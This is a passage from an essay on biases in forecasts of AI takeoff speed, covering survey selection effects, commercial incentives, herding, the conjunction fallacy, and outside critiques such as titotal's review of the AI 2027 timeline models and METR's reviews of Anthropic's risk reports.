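In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median probability that AGI conference participants gave to a very fast takeoff was three times that given by the most cited authors. The conference participants were also the most willing to reply and supplied 42% of the answers, which pulled the overall figures towards a fast takeoff. The most cited authors may also have been biased, since older researchers who made their names with earlier methods may doubt that newer ones will go far. We can't tell from the survey data which group was closer to the truth.

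Self-selected audiences can differ even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median person at a public event at Harvard put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment at about 50%. AI researchers gave 5% on a nearly identical question in the 2023 survey. More than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, so selection probably explains only part of the gap.

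The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, so the people who responded may have differed from those who didn't. Its organisers tried to limit this problem by paying people to respond and by not mentioning risk in the invitation. AI Impacts reports that people who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't produce the 5% median, but AI Impacts doesn't report the same check for the takeoff questions. Some selection also made the forecasts later, because researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected human-level machines earlier than others did and were less likely to respond.

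A survey of published authors may also miss researchers at leading companies who no longer publish much. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that their views often differed by employer. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI that could do AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some company researchers said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the companies. If so, surveys of academics will understate how plausible the field as a whole finds a rapid takeoff, and interviews at companies will overstate it.

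These interviews have selection problems too. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Field and colleagues found seven of them by searching for papers on subjects such as intelligence explosions, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but this is weak evidence of how common their view is among AI researchers generally.

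To detect selection bias, a reader can ask who received the question, who answered it, and whether people with little interest in the subject gave different answers. If the groups disagree, reporting their answers separately is better than averaging them, because the average depends mostly on how many people in each group answered.

### Money and reputation

Companies that need investors have a reason to promise fast progress. Field and colleagues heard this from several of their more sceptical interviewees, and a start-up founder told them that AI companies had to raise another $20 billion every year. Academics described pressure in the other direction. One said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor said that academics who don't criticise can look as if they don't know enough. A company researcher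 thought academics also feared losing funding.

All of this is testimony, often about other people's motives, so it shows that the pressures exist but not how much they change anyone's forecast. The available scores suggest that commercial pressure may have only a modest effect, since Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Companies also have reasons to play down a takeoff, because a government that expected one might regulate them more strictly.

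Research organisations have interests too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers distrusted the 2023 survey because its organiser, AI Impacts, had received money from funders who promote effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes extreme risks from AI seriously. AI Impacts replies that such funding is easy to get, so it has little reason to please anyone. A more convincing answer is that Grace and colleagues published the survey's questions and anonymised data, so critics can check for distortion themselves.

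Comparing former and current employees partly tests whether commercial incentives bias their views, because former employees have seen a company's work but no longer depend on its salary. In Field and colleagues' sample, the four former employees had mixed views on how clear the path was, while most current employees thought it was clear. We would expect this difference if incentives mattered, but four people is a very small sample, and some may have left because they already disagreed.

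The divide between companies and universities may also come from differences in information. One interviewee attributed it largely to having seen progress from inside a company, where people remembered earlier objections that had turned out to be false. A reader who attributes the whole divide to money would ignore whatever the employees had learned.

### Copying among forecasters

Forecasters read each other's work, and someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's may move it closer to avoid looking foolish. The group then seems to have more evidence than it has. Suppose the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ. Averaging n of them is then only as useful as averaging

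n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. If ρ is 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two.

Copying others' views strengthens whatever a group already believes, so it can favour either a fast or a slow takeoff. The evidence of such copying among AI forecasters is mostly indirect. Field and colleagues' interviewees generally said that their colleagues held similar views, but copying, selection and shared information would each produce this. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so copying doesn't produce complete agreement.

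They also argue that the move towards earlier AGI dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But this agreement strengthens the signal only to the extent that the methods are independent. People who answer surveys can read about the models, modellers choose their inputs partly by judgement, and everyone saw ChatGPT. To detect copying, a reader can ask each forecaster what evidence they have that the others lack, and whether they wrote down an estimate before seeing anyone else's.

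### Detailed stories

Adding details to a prediction can make it more convincing, although it cannot make it more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in experiments they published in 1983. They described Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked which statement about her was more probable. About 85% of participants thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. They cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. In another experiment, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries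 would then break off relations, and gave a higher figure.

Scenarios of AI takeoff seem likely to have the same effect, but none of the surveys here tests this. The best-known detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, describes a rapid takeoff, so the bias probably favours rapid takeoff at present. A sceptic can make the same mistake with a story in which chips run short, investors lose patience and regulators step in.

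The remedy is to estimate the probability of rapid takeoff before reading a detailed scenario about it. Suppose a reader gives rapid takeoff a 30% chance, and a scenario adds five details, each 70% likely given the takeoff and the details before it. The whole scenario then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7⁵, or about 5%. A reader who feels that it is 20% likely should look for the mistake, which could be in the 30% estimate. The low probability of the full scenario isn't evidence against rapid takeoff, which could happen in many other ways.

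Survey questions that combine several developments into one scenario have the same problem. *Introducing LEAP* describes the "rapid" scenario shown to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which included prize-worthy novels, years of research compressed into days, and new cancer cures that AI had developed independently. Someone who expected the faster research but not the cures could not have expressed that view exactly. Separate questions about each part would avoid this.

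### Expecting tomorrow to resemble today

People often expect conditions to stay roughly as they are, partly because this is usually right and partly because a very different future is hard to imagine. In AI forecasting, this bias favours slow takeoff, and the evidence that the bias exists is fairly good.

One example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. When its survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI completed with 80% reliability took skilled humans 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months. Williams notes that time horizons at 50% reliability had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, but every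 three to four months since 2024. If the faster trend also held at 80% reliability, the horizon would reach six to ten hours by the end of 2026. All three groups therefore expected progress to slow to about its older pace or below it. By Todd's count, AI had already reached three hours in April.

Published AI researchers showed a similar tendency. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but AI did it in three. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which they expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Little more than a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, their estimate was 13 years earlier. They may have been too slow to notice previous progress, or have overreacted to one impressive product.

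People can also make the opposite error and overreact, treating the latest burst of progress as permanent. In all three surveys, most researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. That may be true, but people also remember recent advances more easily. Forecasters who expect one year of fast progress to continue for several more therefore need the same scrutiny as those who expect a return to normal. Academics may rely too much on their memory of decades of failed promises, and company staff on their memory of two years of success.

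A forecaster can guard against both errors by writing down what the long trend, the recent trend and no further progress would each imply, then giving a reason for choosing among them. Asking how many months each doubling takes also helps, because "3.4 hours" sounds like rapid progress to someone who hasn't worked out the rate.

### What a charge of bias can establish

Showing that a forecaster has a bias doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. If a company's chief scientist publishes a growth model with public data, the scientist's shares in the company don't change the arithmetic. Critics still have to find a false premise, a bad measurement or a faulty step. Nearly everyone in this debate has some motive that could bias them, so a reader who rejected every biased forecaster would have almost no forecasts left to consider.

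Bias matters more when readers have to rely on a forecaster's judgement. Suppose a reader gives a rapid takeoff a 20% chance, and a chief scientist then announces that one is coming. The numbers below are invented:

| Chief scientist | Chance of the announcement if a rapid takeoff is coming | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 53% |
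| Under some commercial pressure | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Would announce it in any case | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |

Even in the worst case, if the scientist would have made the announcement anyway, it is no evidence for or against a rapid takeoff, so the reader's estimate only returns to 20%. For the same reason, a statement against the speaker's interests, such as an academic's prediction of an intelligence explosion despite the risk of ridicule, deserves extra weight.

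Bias should also lower trust when the forecaster chooses which evidence others see. The published figures may all be accurate and still give a false picture if unfavourable ones were withheld. The best response is to ask for the missing evidence or look for it in the work of people with different interests.

Readers have biases too, and they can easily dismiss unwelcome conclusions by accusing the forecaster of bias. Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the investor Warren Buffett, had made the same prediction. If the argument then seems much better or worse, the reader has been judging the forecaster rather than the argument. This test works best for predictions by non-experts, whose authority should count for nothing. An expert's identity can reasonably matter when part of the case rests on experience they can't fully explain.

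We can sometimes test whether a suspected bias affects people's judgement. In the survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. If general enthusiasm had distorted the first group's judgement, or general caution the second's, that group should have done noticeably worse. The result doesn't rule out a bias that affects only long-range forecasts, but it makes dismissing either group outright hard to justify.

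## Red-teaming a forecast with outside critics

People tend to recheck a calculation only when its answer surprises them, so forecasters easily miss mistakes that support what they already believe. Red-teaming means having people outside the team search for faults in an argument or model. A good critic can show which step is wrong and how much correcting it changes the answer.

### A procedure

1. Choose critics who don't depend on the forecaster for money, work or access, including at least one who doubts the conclusion.
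2. Give them the code, the data and every input value, before publication if possible.
3. Agree in writing what they may publish. The forecaster may need to remove secrets, but should have no power to block an unfavourable review.
4. Ask them to attack first the premises that change the answer most.
5. Require a written reply to each objection.
6. Record what changed, with the forecast before and after, and keep the old version available.

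The fourth step saves the most time. In a model of the feedback loop, the premises to attack first are usually the starting pace and the assumption that r stays above 1. A critic who objects to everything in page order may run out of time before reaching either.

### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timeline models

The best-documented case went through most of these steps, though nobody organised it. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. He worked on it in his spare time and said he was no expert on AI. The forecasters had already published their code, which was only about 300 lines long. They also answered his questions, and Eli Lifland checked his draft for factual errors.

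titotal examined only the timeline forecast, which estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive. The takeoff forecast begins at that point, so his objections mostly concern when a takeoff would start and say little about how long it would last.

The simpler of the two timeline models extends METR's time horizons into the future. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, each gave a probability of roughly 40–45% to a curve that grows faster than exponentially. It has these inputs:

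- The time horizon at 80% reliability starts at 15 minutes in 2025.
- The first doubling takes 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.
- Each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

On this curve, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029, so the formula gives no meaningful value for 2030. The time to reach that point is always ten times the first doubling time, whatever the starting horizon, so the forecasters' range for the first doubling time gives anything from 25 to 90 months.

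It does affect when the curve reaches a finite target, but only slightly. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years, or some 20,000 working hours. The first n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which gives these times to reach his target:

| Starting horizon | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
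| 15 minutes | 37 | 73 |
| 1 second | 42 | 117 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45 | 234 |

The curve assumes that doubling times shrink. If AI in 2025 had been able to do only tasks that take a human 15 nanoseconds, the curve would have predicted a ten-year horizon just eight months later than it did. With a constant doubling time, the same change adds more than 13 years. titotal reports that a Reddit user ran the forecasters' simulation with the 15-nanosecond start. The most likely arrival date was still 2026. The median was 2035 because the simulation also includes runs in which doubling times don't shrink in this way.

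The forecast barely responds to present ability, so its date depends mostly on the 10% figure. The ten-year horizon arrives after 51 months if the figure is 5%, and after 28 months if it is 15%. The original model included no uncertainty about the 10%, and titotal found no good argument for choosing that number.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo had a partial defence. The model stops using the curve once AI reaches the horizon needed for a superhuman coder, so the infinite part never enters the forecast. They also thought that someone who can manage a hundred-year project may need few extra skills to manage a thousand-year one, whereas going from one-day to ten-day tasks could require many. titotal answered that the curve would eventually go from a thousand years of work to ten thousand in about five weeks, too little time to train a much better system.

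Lifland's argument makes it plausible that doublings get easier at very long horizons. But the original model applied the shrinkage from 15 minutes onwards, where he says the argument is much weaker. The version he released in June 2025 treated the 10% as uncertain and delayed the shrinkage in many runs. titotal thought the delay was no better justified than the original assumption.

### Other objections

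Several of the remaining objections concerned differences between what the forecasters wrote and what their code did.

| Objection | Reply | Importance for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The version labelled "exponential" also accelerates, because every version adds a speed-up from AI doing research | The write-up should have made this clearer | Readers could think that about half the probability rested on a simple trend |
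| The speed-up formula gives implausible results for past years | The forecasters had not studied this part closely but found the speed-up reasonable | Large |
| The second model appears to use a curve fitted to benchmark scores, but the code uses dates that the forecasters chose | Judgement should adjust the fit, but the write-up should have mentioned it | Moderate |
| A widely shared graph did not come from the model | Correct, with an apology | None for the date, but it misled people about how well the model fitted |
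| Shorter delays before companies release a model are not evidence of acceleration | Correct, and the forecasters withdrew the argument | Small |

The second objection shows how critics can test a forecast without new data. The forecasters had set the current speed-up at about 1.1, meaning that AI made progress about 10% faster. titotal ran their formula backwards and found that it implied progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated a gain of 3–30% from AI over that period. The formula treated all progress as growing with AI's help, so it underestimated how fast human researchers had worked in the past. One reader suggested fixing this by holding the human contribution constant and letting only AI's contribution grow. The speed-up had a large effect on the forecast, since removing it from Lifland's original version of the second model delayed the median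 by four years.

The benchmark objection concerned RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. The write-up described fitting an S-shaped curve to AI scores to estimate when AI would match the best human. Such a fit needs a ceiling, which early data can't determine. The forecasters assumed a maximum score of 2.0, above their estimate of 1.5 for the best human, and reported that trying ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. But those ceilings are all above 1.5, and a ceiling of 1.4 would mean that AI never matches the best human. The fit gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, but the model did not use it. The model used dates that Lifland entered in the code, which ran from September 2025 to January 2031. His wider range may well have been more sensible, but readers who trusted the model because of the fit were mistaken about how it worked.

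titotal also showed how little the historical data could settle. There were only 11 data points, and he fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. One had shrinking doublings like those in *AI 2027*, and its best fit was a reduction of 8.4% per doubling, quite close to the forecasters' 10%. The other sped up more gently and fitted about equally well. By 2030, the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving more weight to some data points than others. They put a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

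This last point is the most damaging because correcting the code could not fix it. If all six curves are consistent with the data, choosing among them is a judgement, and the simulation's precise-looking probabilities can't be more reliable than that judgement.

### The reply, and what changed

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in writing, admitted several mistakes and paid titotal $500 from their existing bounty program for error reports. They did not accept that the critique refuted their main claim, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. Their updated models had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave about a 25–40% chance of one by 2027. Lifland added that someone who ruled out shrinking doubling times but accepted the rest of the model would still get more than 10%.

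The forecasters at first expected the critique to leave their overall median roughly where it was. Lifland later edited the reply to say that changes resulting from the critique might plausibly move the median significantly. This small edit is useful to have on record because a first reply to criticism usually comes before anyone has rerun the model.

They also defended publishing an imperfect model, calling theirs the "least bad" one available. They said it let others see where their dates came from, and they challenged critics to build a better one. titotal declined to offer an alternative because he thought his own would be just as shaky. He preferred plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and he objected most to people basing life decisions on such models. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to him, praises the critique but disagrees about the models' usefulness.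 Another reader pointed out that someone who is extremely uncertain should still allow for the possibility of a superhuman coder in 2027, and that failing to prepare for one could also turn out badly.

A company or government has to plan for some range of dates, so refusing to use any model doesn't avoid the problem. But the best available model may still be inaccurate, and a planner needs to know how accurate it is. One commenter said the write-up had blurred two kinds of evidence. A trend extended without adjustment is evidence from data, while a model whose inputs its builders chose by intuition is mainly evidence of what those builders think. Their opinion may still be worth a lot if they have forecast well before. Lifland mostly agreed, and said that the number of freely chosen inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast.

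Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, was grateful for the critique's substance but disliked the word "bad" in its title and thought that in several places it demanded too close a match with past data. The complaint about past data fits some of the critique's objections better than others. It hardly matters if a curve misses the earliest language models, whose time horizons were a few seconds, but it is a much more serious problem if the formula that produces the future speed-up gives the wrong speed-up for the past three years.

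The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model replaced both timeline models and gave later dates. The forecasters attributed the delay mainly to assuming a smaller speed-up from AI in the years before coding is fully automated. titotal had tested that part by running it backwards. They still allowed for successive doublings getting easier, so that dispute remained open. Someone at METR then built a simplified version of the new model, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. Rebuilding a model in a simpler form is another good way to test it, because it shows which of the original complications affect the answer.

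### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A critic can work as titotal did only if the forecasters publish their code. When the evidence is inside a company, the company has to give someone access, and it will want conditions. METR's reviews of two Anthropic reports on the risks of AI automating research show how much a review depends on those conditions.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic's argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, replace an entry-level researcher.

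METR found several faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had privately thought the chance was 40%, the results would have looked the same as if they had thought it was 1%.
- The survey's opening told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out. The heading above the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged low answers.
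- Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers implied low risk.
- One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, yet Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

METR's own developer trials had also made it doubt that people can judge how much AI helps them.

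Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. Another objection, from METR, was that AI could greatly speed up progress without full automation, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans chose the direction. Even a perfect survey showing that the model couldn't fully automate research would therefore not have established that the risk was low.

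METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The review graded the reasoning and the clarity of the evidence separately from whether METR agreed with each claim. More reviews of forecasts should do this, because a single overall grade would have hidden either the weak argument or the agreement.

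METR published two versions of the review. The original covers the report as METR received it, and the updated one assumes corrections Anthropic was expected to make, including one to the miscounted answer. METR recommends reading the original. An appendix lists the two objections METR dropped, so readers can see what the criticism changed.

The terms were weaker because Anthropic could veto publication altogether, although it didn't use this power and removed nothing. It did let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. But a critic who knows about a veto may still soften the wording to avoid one, and readers couldn't detect that. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only the removal of sensitive information.

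The second review, of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, appeared in November alongside METR's assessment of how much faster Anthropic's research had become. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

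As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic can reach this threshold by making as much progress in one year as it would in two at the baseline pace, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that the true figure could plausibly be above two, and left this out of the public version.

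An example with invented error margins shows why METR objected. If the estimate is 1.97 and its error has a standard deviation of 0.2, there is a 44% chance that the true factor is above 2. If the estimate is biased upwards and should be 1.8, the chance is 16%. "Less than two" accurately describes the central estimate in both cases, but a reader would hardly guess from it that the chance of having crossed the threshold might be as high as 16% or 44%. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

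METR's finding was modest. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July. Cotra concluded from the public assessment that Anthropic had crossed it by November. On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, because its policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. The timing is weak evidence that the review changed Anthropic's mind, because Anthropic gave different grounds in the filing and had already warned in an earlier version that it might meet the threshold imminently.

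The new determination is also harder to check than the old estimate. METR could recalculate a factor from figures that Anthropic already had, but the new determination depends on Anthropic's forecasts for models that don't yet exist. METR had to leave those forecasts out of its public assessment, and the filing doesn't identify the models or give any dates.

| | titotal, June 2025 | METR, May 2026 | METR, November 2026 |
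|---|---|---|---|
| How the review began | The critic volunteered | By agreement with Anthropic | By agreement with Anthropic |
| Evidence the critic saw | Public code and write-up, and answers from the forecasters | Survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and other internal material | The private report and extensive internal data |
| The forecaster's power over publication | None | Removal of sensitive information, and a general veto | Removal of non-public information |
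| Whether outsiders can repeat the check | Yes | In part | Mostly not |

Greater access let METR find things no outsider could have, such as the factor of 1.97. It also meant that readers had to trust METR, whereas anyone who doubted titotal could run the code. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A forecaster with secret inputs could reduce the problem by publishing the model with ranges in their place, so that outsiders could at least test its structure.

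### Commissioned reviews

An earlier design comes from the reviews of a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The report is about risk, not the speed of takeoff, but it divides its argument into six premises and gives each a probability: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith's employer, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the reviews from people with very different views and published them.

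The reviewers' overall probabilities ranged from far below 1% (David Thorstad) to above 75% (the AI safety researcher Nate Soares). The premises made it easier to see where each reviewer disagreed with Carlsmith. For example, someone who put the third premise at 5% instead of 40% but accepted his other figures would arrive at about 0.6%. Carlsmith could then focus his reply on that premise.

Reviewers who fill in probabilities for the author's premises work within the author's way of dividing up the problem, so they may not notice a missing premise or another route to the same outcome. It would help to ask critics for their own overall estimate and list of premises before they see the author's.

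The 2026 RAND report by Sarma and colleagues called for independent stress-testing of AGI forecasts. So far, most such testing has depended on volunteers or on the goodwill of the organisation under review. titotal's critique grew almost as long as the document it criticised, and $500 is poor pay for that much work. A funder or government agency that uses forecasts could pay critics in advance, whatever they find, and choose them without asking the forecasters. It could also commission the same scrutiny of slow-takeoff forecasts, which often go untested because their proponents publish no model for critics to run.

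### How red-teaming fails

An author who picks the critics can get a favourable review without anyone being dishonest. If five competent critics each have an independent 30% chance of missing a serious fault, there is an 83% chance that at least one will miss it, and an author who publicises only the kindest review can make the forecast look well tested. Authors can prevent this by naming all the critics in advance and publishing every review.

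Having many reviewers isn't enough if none of them examines the part that matters. The *AI 2027* team said that hundreds of people had reviewed the scenario, including Yoshua Bengio. Some of them saw only parts of it, and people who read a story for plausibility have no reason to open the code behind an appendix. *The practical value of flawed models* describes running the code and setting the probability of shrinking doublings to about zero because they looked suspicious, but its author missed many of the problems that titotal later found. A list of reviewers should therefore specify what each one checked.

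It can be hard to tell from a review's title alone whether the reviewer is independent. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. The review may contain good objections, but Claude is an AI model that Anthropic trained, so its review can't replace an outside critic's.

Critics can also find real faults that make little difference to the result. One version of the *AI 2027* graph carelessly showed the latest model with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. A long list of such errors makes a forecast look worthless. But putting the wrong figure into the curve with shrinking doubling times would have brought the ten-year horizon forward by less than a month, while changing the shrinkage from 10% to 5% delays it by 14 months. Critics should report how much each fault changes the forecast, and readers should give little weight to the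 number of faults.

Small faults matter when they suggest that the forecaster is careless or is trying to make the evidence look better. The same graph left out the two oldest models, which would have made the curve fit less well. Kokotajlo explained that the team had drawn an approximate curve because extracting one from the real model would have taken more time, but a graph that people share as evidence for a model has to come from that model.

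When a critique discredits a model, readers should discard only the support that model gave the forecast. The most tempting mistake is to treat the broken model as proof of the opposite conclusion. Suppose a reader gave a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 a 20% chance, then raised this to 40% after seeing the *AI 2027* model. If titotal's critique convinces the reader that the model is worthless, the estimate should return to 20%. Going lower requires other evidence. The model's failure may provide a little, because a case is slightly more doubtful if able people who want to make it can only do so with a bad model. But this is much weaker evidence than an argument that the event won't happen. titotal wrote that he was confident a software-only singularity would not work, but his critique contains no argument for this, and another commenter asked him where he had made one.

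Someone who rejected the *AI 2027* curve and went back to the long-run trend would have made a worse forecast for April 2026 than someone who kept the curve. If the 80% horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025, the long-run trend of one doubling every seven months would have brought it to a little under an hour by April 2026. The *AI 2027* curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, would have brought it to about 2.4 hours, and a steady doubling every three and a half months would have brought it to 3.3 hours. By Todd's count, the actual figure was about three hours.

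A steady fast trend fits the result at least as well as the model does, but reaches the ten-year horizon 57 months from the start instead of 37, so the result doesn't vindicate the model. One of titotal's six curves followed the faster trend, so the result doesn't refute him either. By November 2026, the forecasters had corrected their model, moved its dates years later, and then moved them most of the way back because of new measurements. The criticisms that led them to change the model could all have been right, even though the change made the forecast worse for a while.

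## Devil's advocacy, premortems and other group exercises

Outside critics usually see a forecast only when it is nearly finished, and good ones are hard to find. Until then, a team can use exercises that make it argue against its own view. Psychologists and management researchers have tested several of these, mostly on short business, intelligence-analysis or laboratory tasks. Most tests measured how highly judges rated a group's plan, how many problems people listed, or how confident they felt. Few measured whether people's probabilities became more accurate, which matters most for a forecast.

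### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

In devil's advocacy, someone has to argue against a view whatever that person believes. A group can do it like this:

1. Half the group writes down a recommendation and the assumptions behind it.
2. The other half attacks both, without proposing a plan of its own.
3. The first half revises the recommendation, and the exchange continues until everyone can accept the result.

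In dialectical inquiry, the second half of the group builds a rival plan from assumptions that contradict the first half's, instead of attacking the first half's plan. The two halves debate, agree on which assumptions have survived, and base a joint recommendation on those.

Suppose a team forecasts that AI software will improve a thousandfold within six months of full automation, because it assumes that the first doubling takes one month and that r is 1.2. A devil's advocate would ask what evidence supports the one-month figure. In dialectical inquiry, half the team might instead assume a first doubling of six months and an r of 0.7, and forecast that the same improvement would take 15 years. The other half would then have to defend the original inputs against a complete alternative, which is harder than answering objections one at a time.

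In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary consensus discussion, using groups of business students. Judges rated the adversarial groups' recommendations and assumptions more highly. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily, so using the adversarial methods often may lower a team's morale.

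Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either adversarial method produced better work than the average of their own members. The methods therefore seem to work by helping a group use what its members already know.

Later research has not confirmed the advantage of dialectical inquiry over devil's advocacy. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments as finding that people who had heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who hadn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy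 and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise report that past research found both methods better than relying on an expert's advice without any conflict. That is a fairly weak test, since an unchallenged expert report gives a group little reason to think again. The evidence supports using organised disagreement, but gives little reason to prefer one method to the other.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

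A devil's advocate may not believe the objections, and other members usually know this. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment. Each participant considered a case about compensation and learned that two others agreed with her that it should be low. A third person, B, either agreed too or argued for high compensation. When B disagreed, some participants believed this was B's real opinion, and others knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The experimenters had written all the arguments in advance, and B's were identical in both cases.

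Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view instead of exploring other possibilities. In a second experiment, published in 2001, Nemeth's group measured the number and quality of solutions that people proposed. The researchers tried three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned role, one whose opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. People who faced a sincere dissenter did better than those who faced any of the three.

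Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Persuading a role-player achieves nothing, because they have no opinion to change. She also says that a single dissenter frees others to disagree, even if the dissenter is wrong, because a majority gets its power from being unanimous.

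In a larger experiment, reported in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others they disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The experiment measured whether groups mainly sought information that supported their preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this tendency more than devil's advocacy did, partly by making the groups less confident.

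A team whose members all agree on whether takeoff will be rapid should invite a colleague who disagrees, and appoint a devil's advocate only if no such colleague is available. Working with a committed opponent over a longer period is a different method with its own rules.

Language models can play the devil's advocate at almost no cost. In a 2024 randomised experiment, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues gave groups an AI system's recommendation, and a language model then objected to either the recommendation or the group's majority view. Objections to the recommendation showed signs of helping groups judge when to rely on the AI, and usually didn't add much to their perceived workload. But a model told to object is an assigned dissenter, so Nemeth's results give reason to expect less from it than from a person who really disagrees. It may still be useful for drafting a list of objections for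 team members to check.

### Considering the opposite

One person can do this exercise alone. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested it in 1984 on students with strong views about the death penalty. The students read two studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether it deters murder. Students who were told to be as objective and unbiased as possible still rated the study that agreed with them as better. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and they largely avoided this bias.

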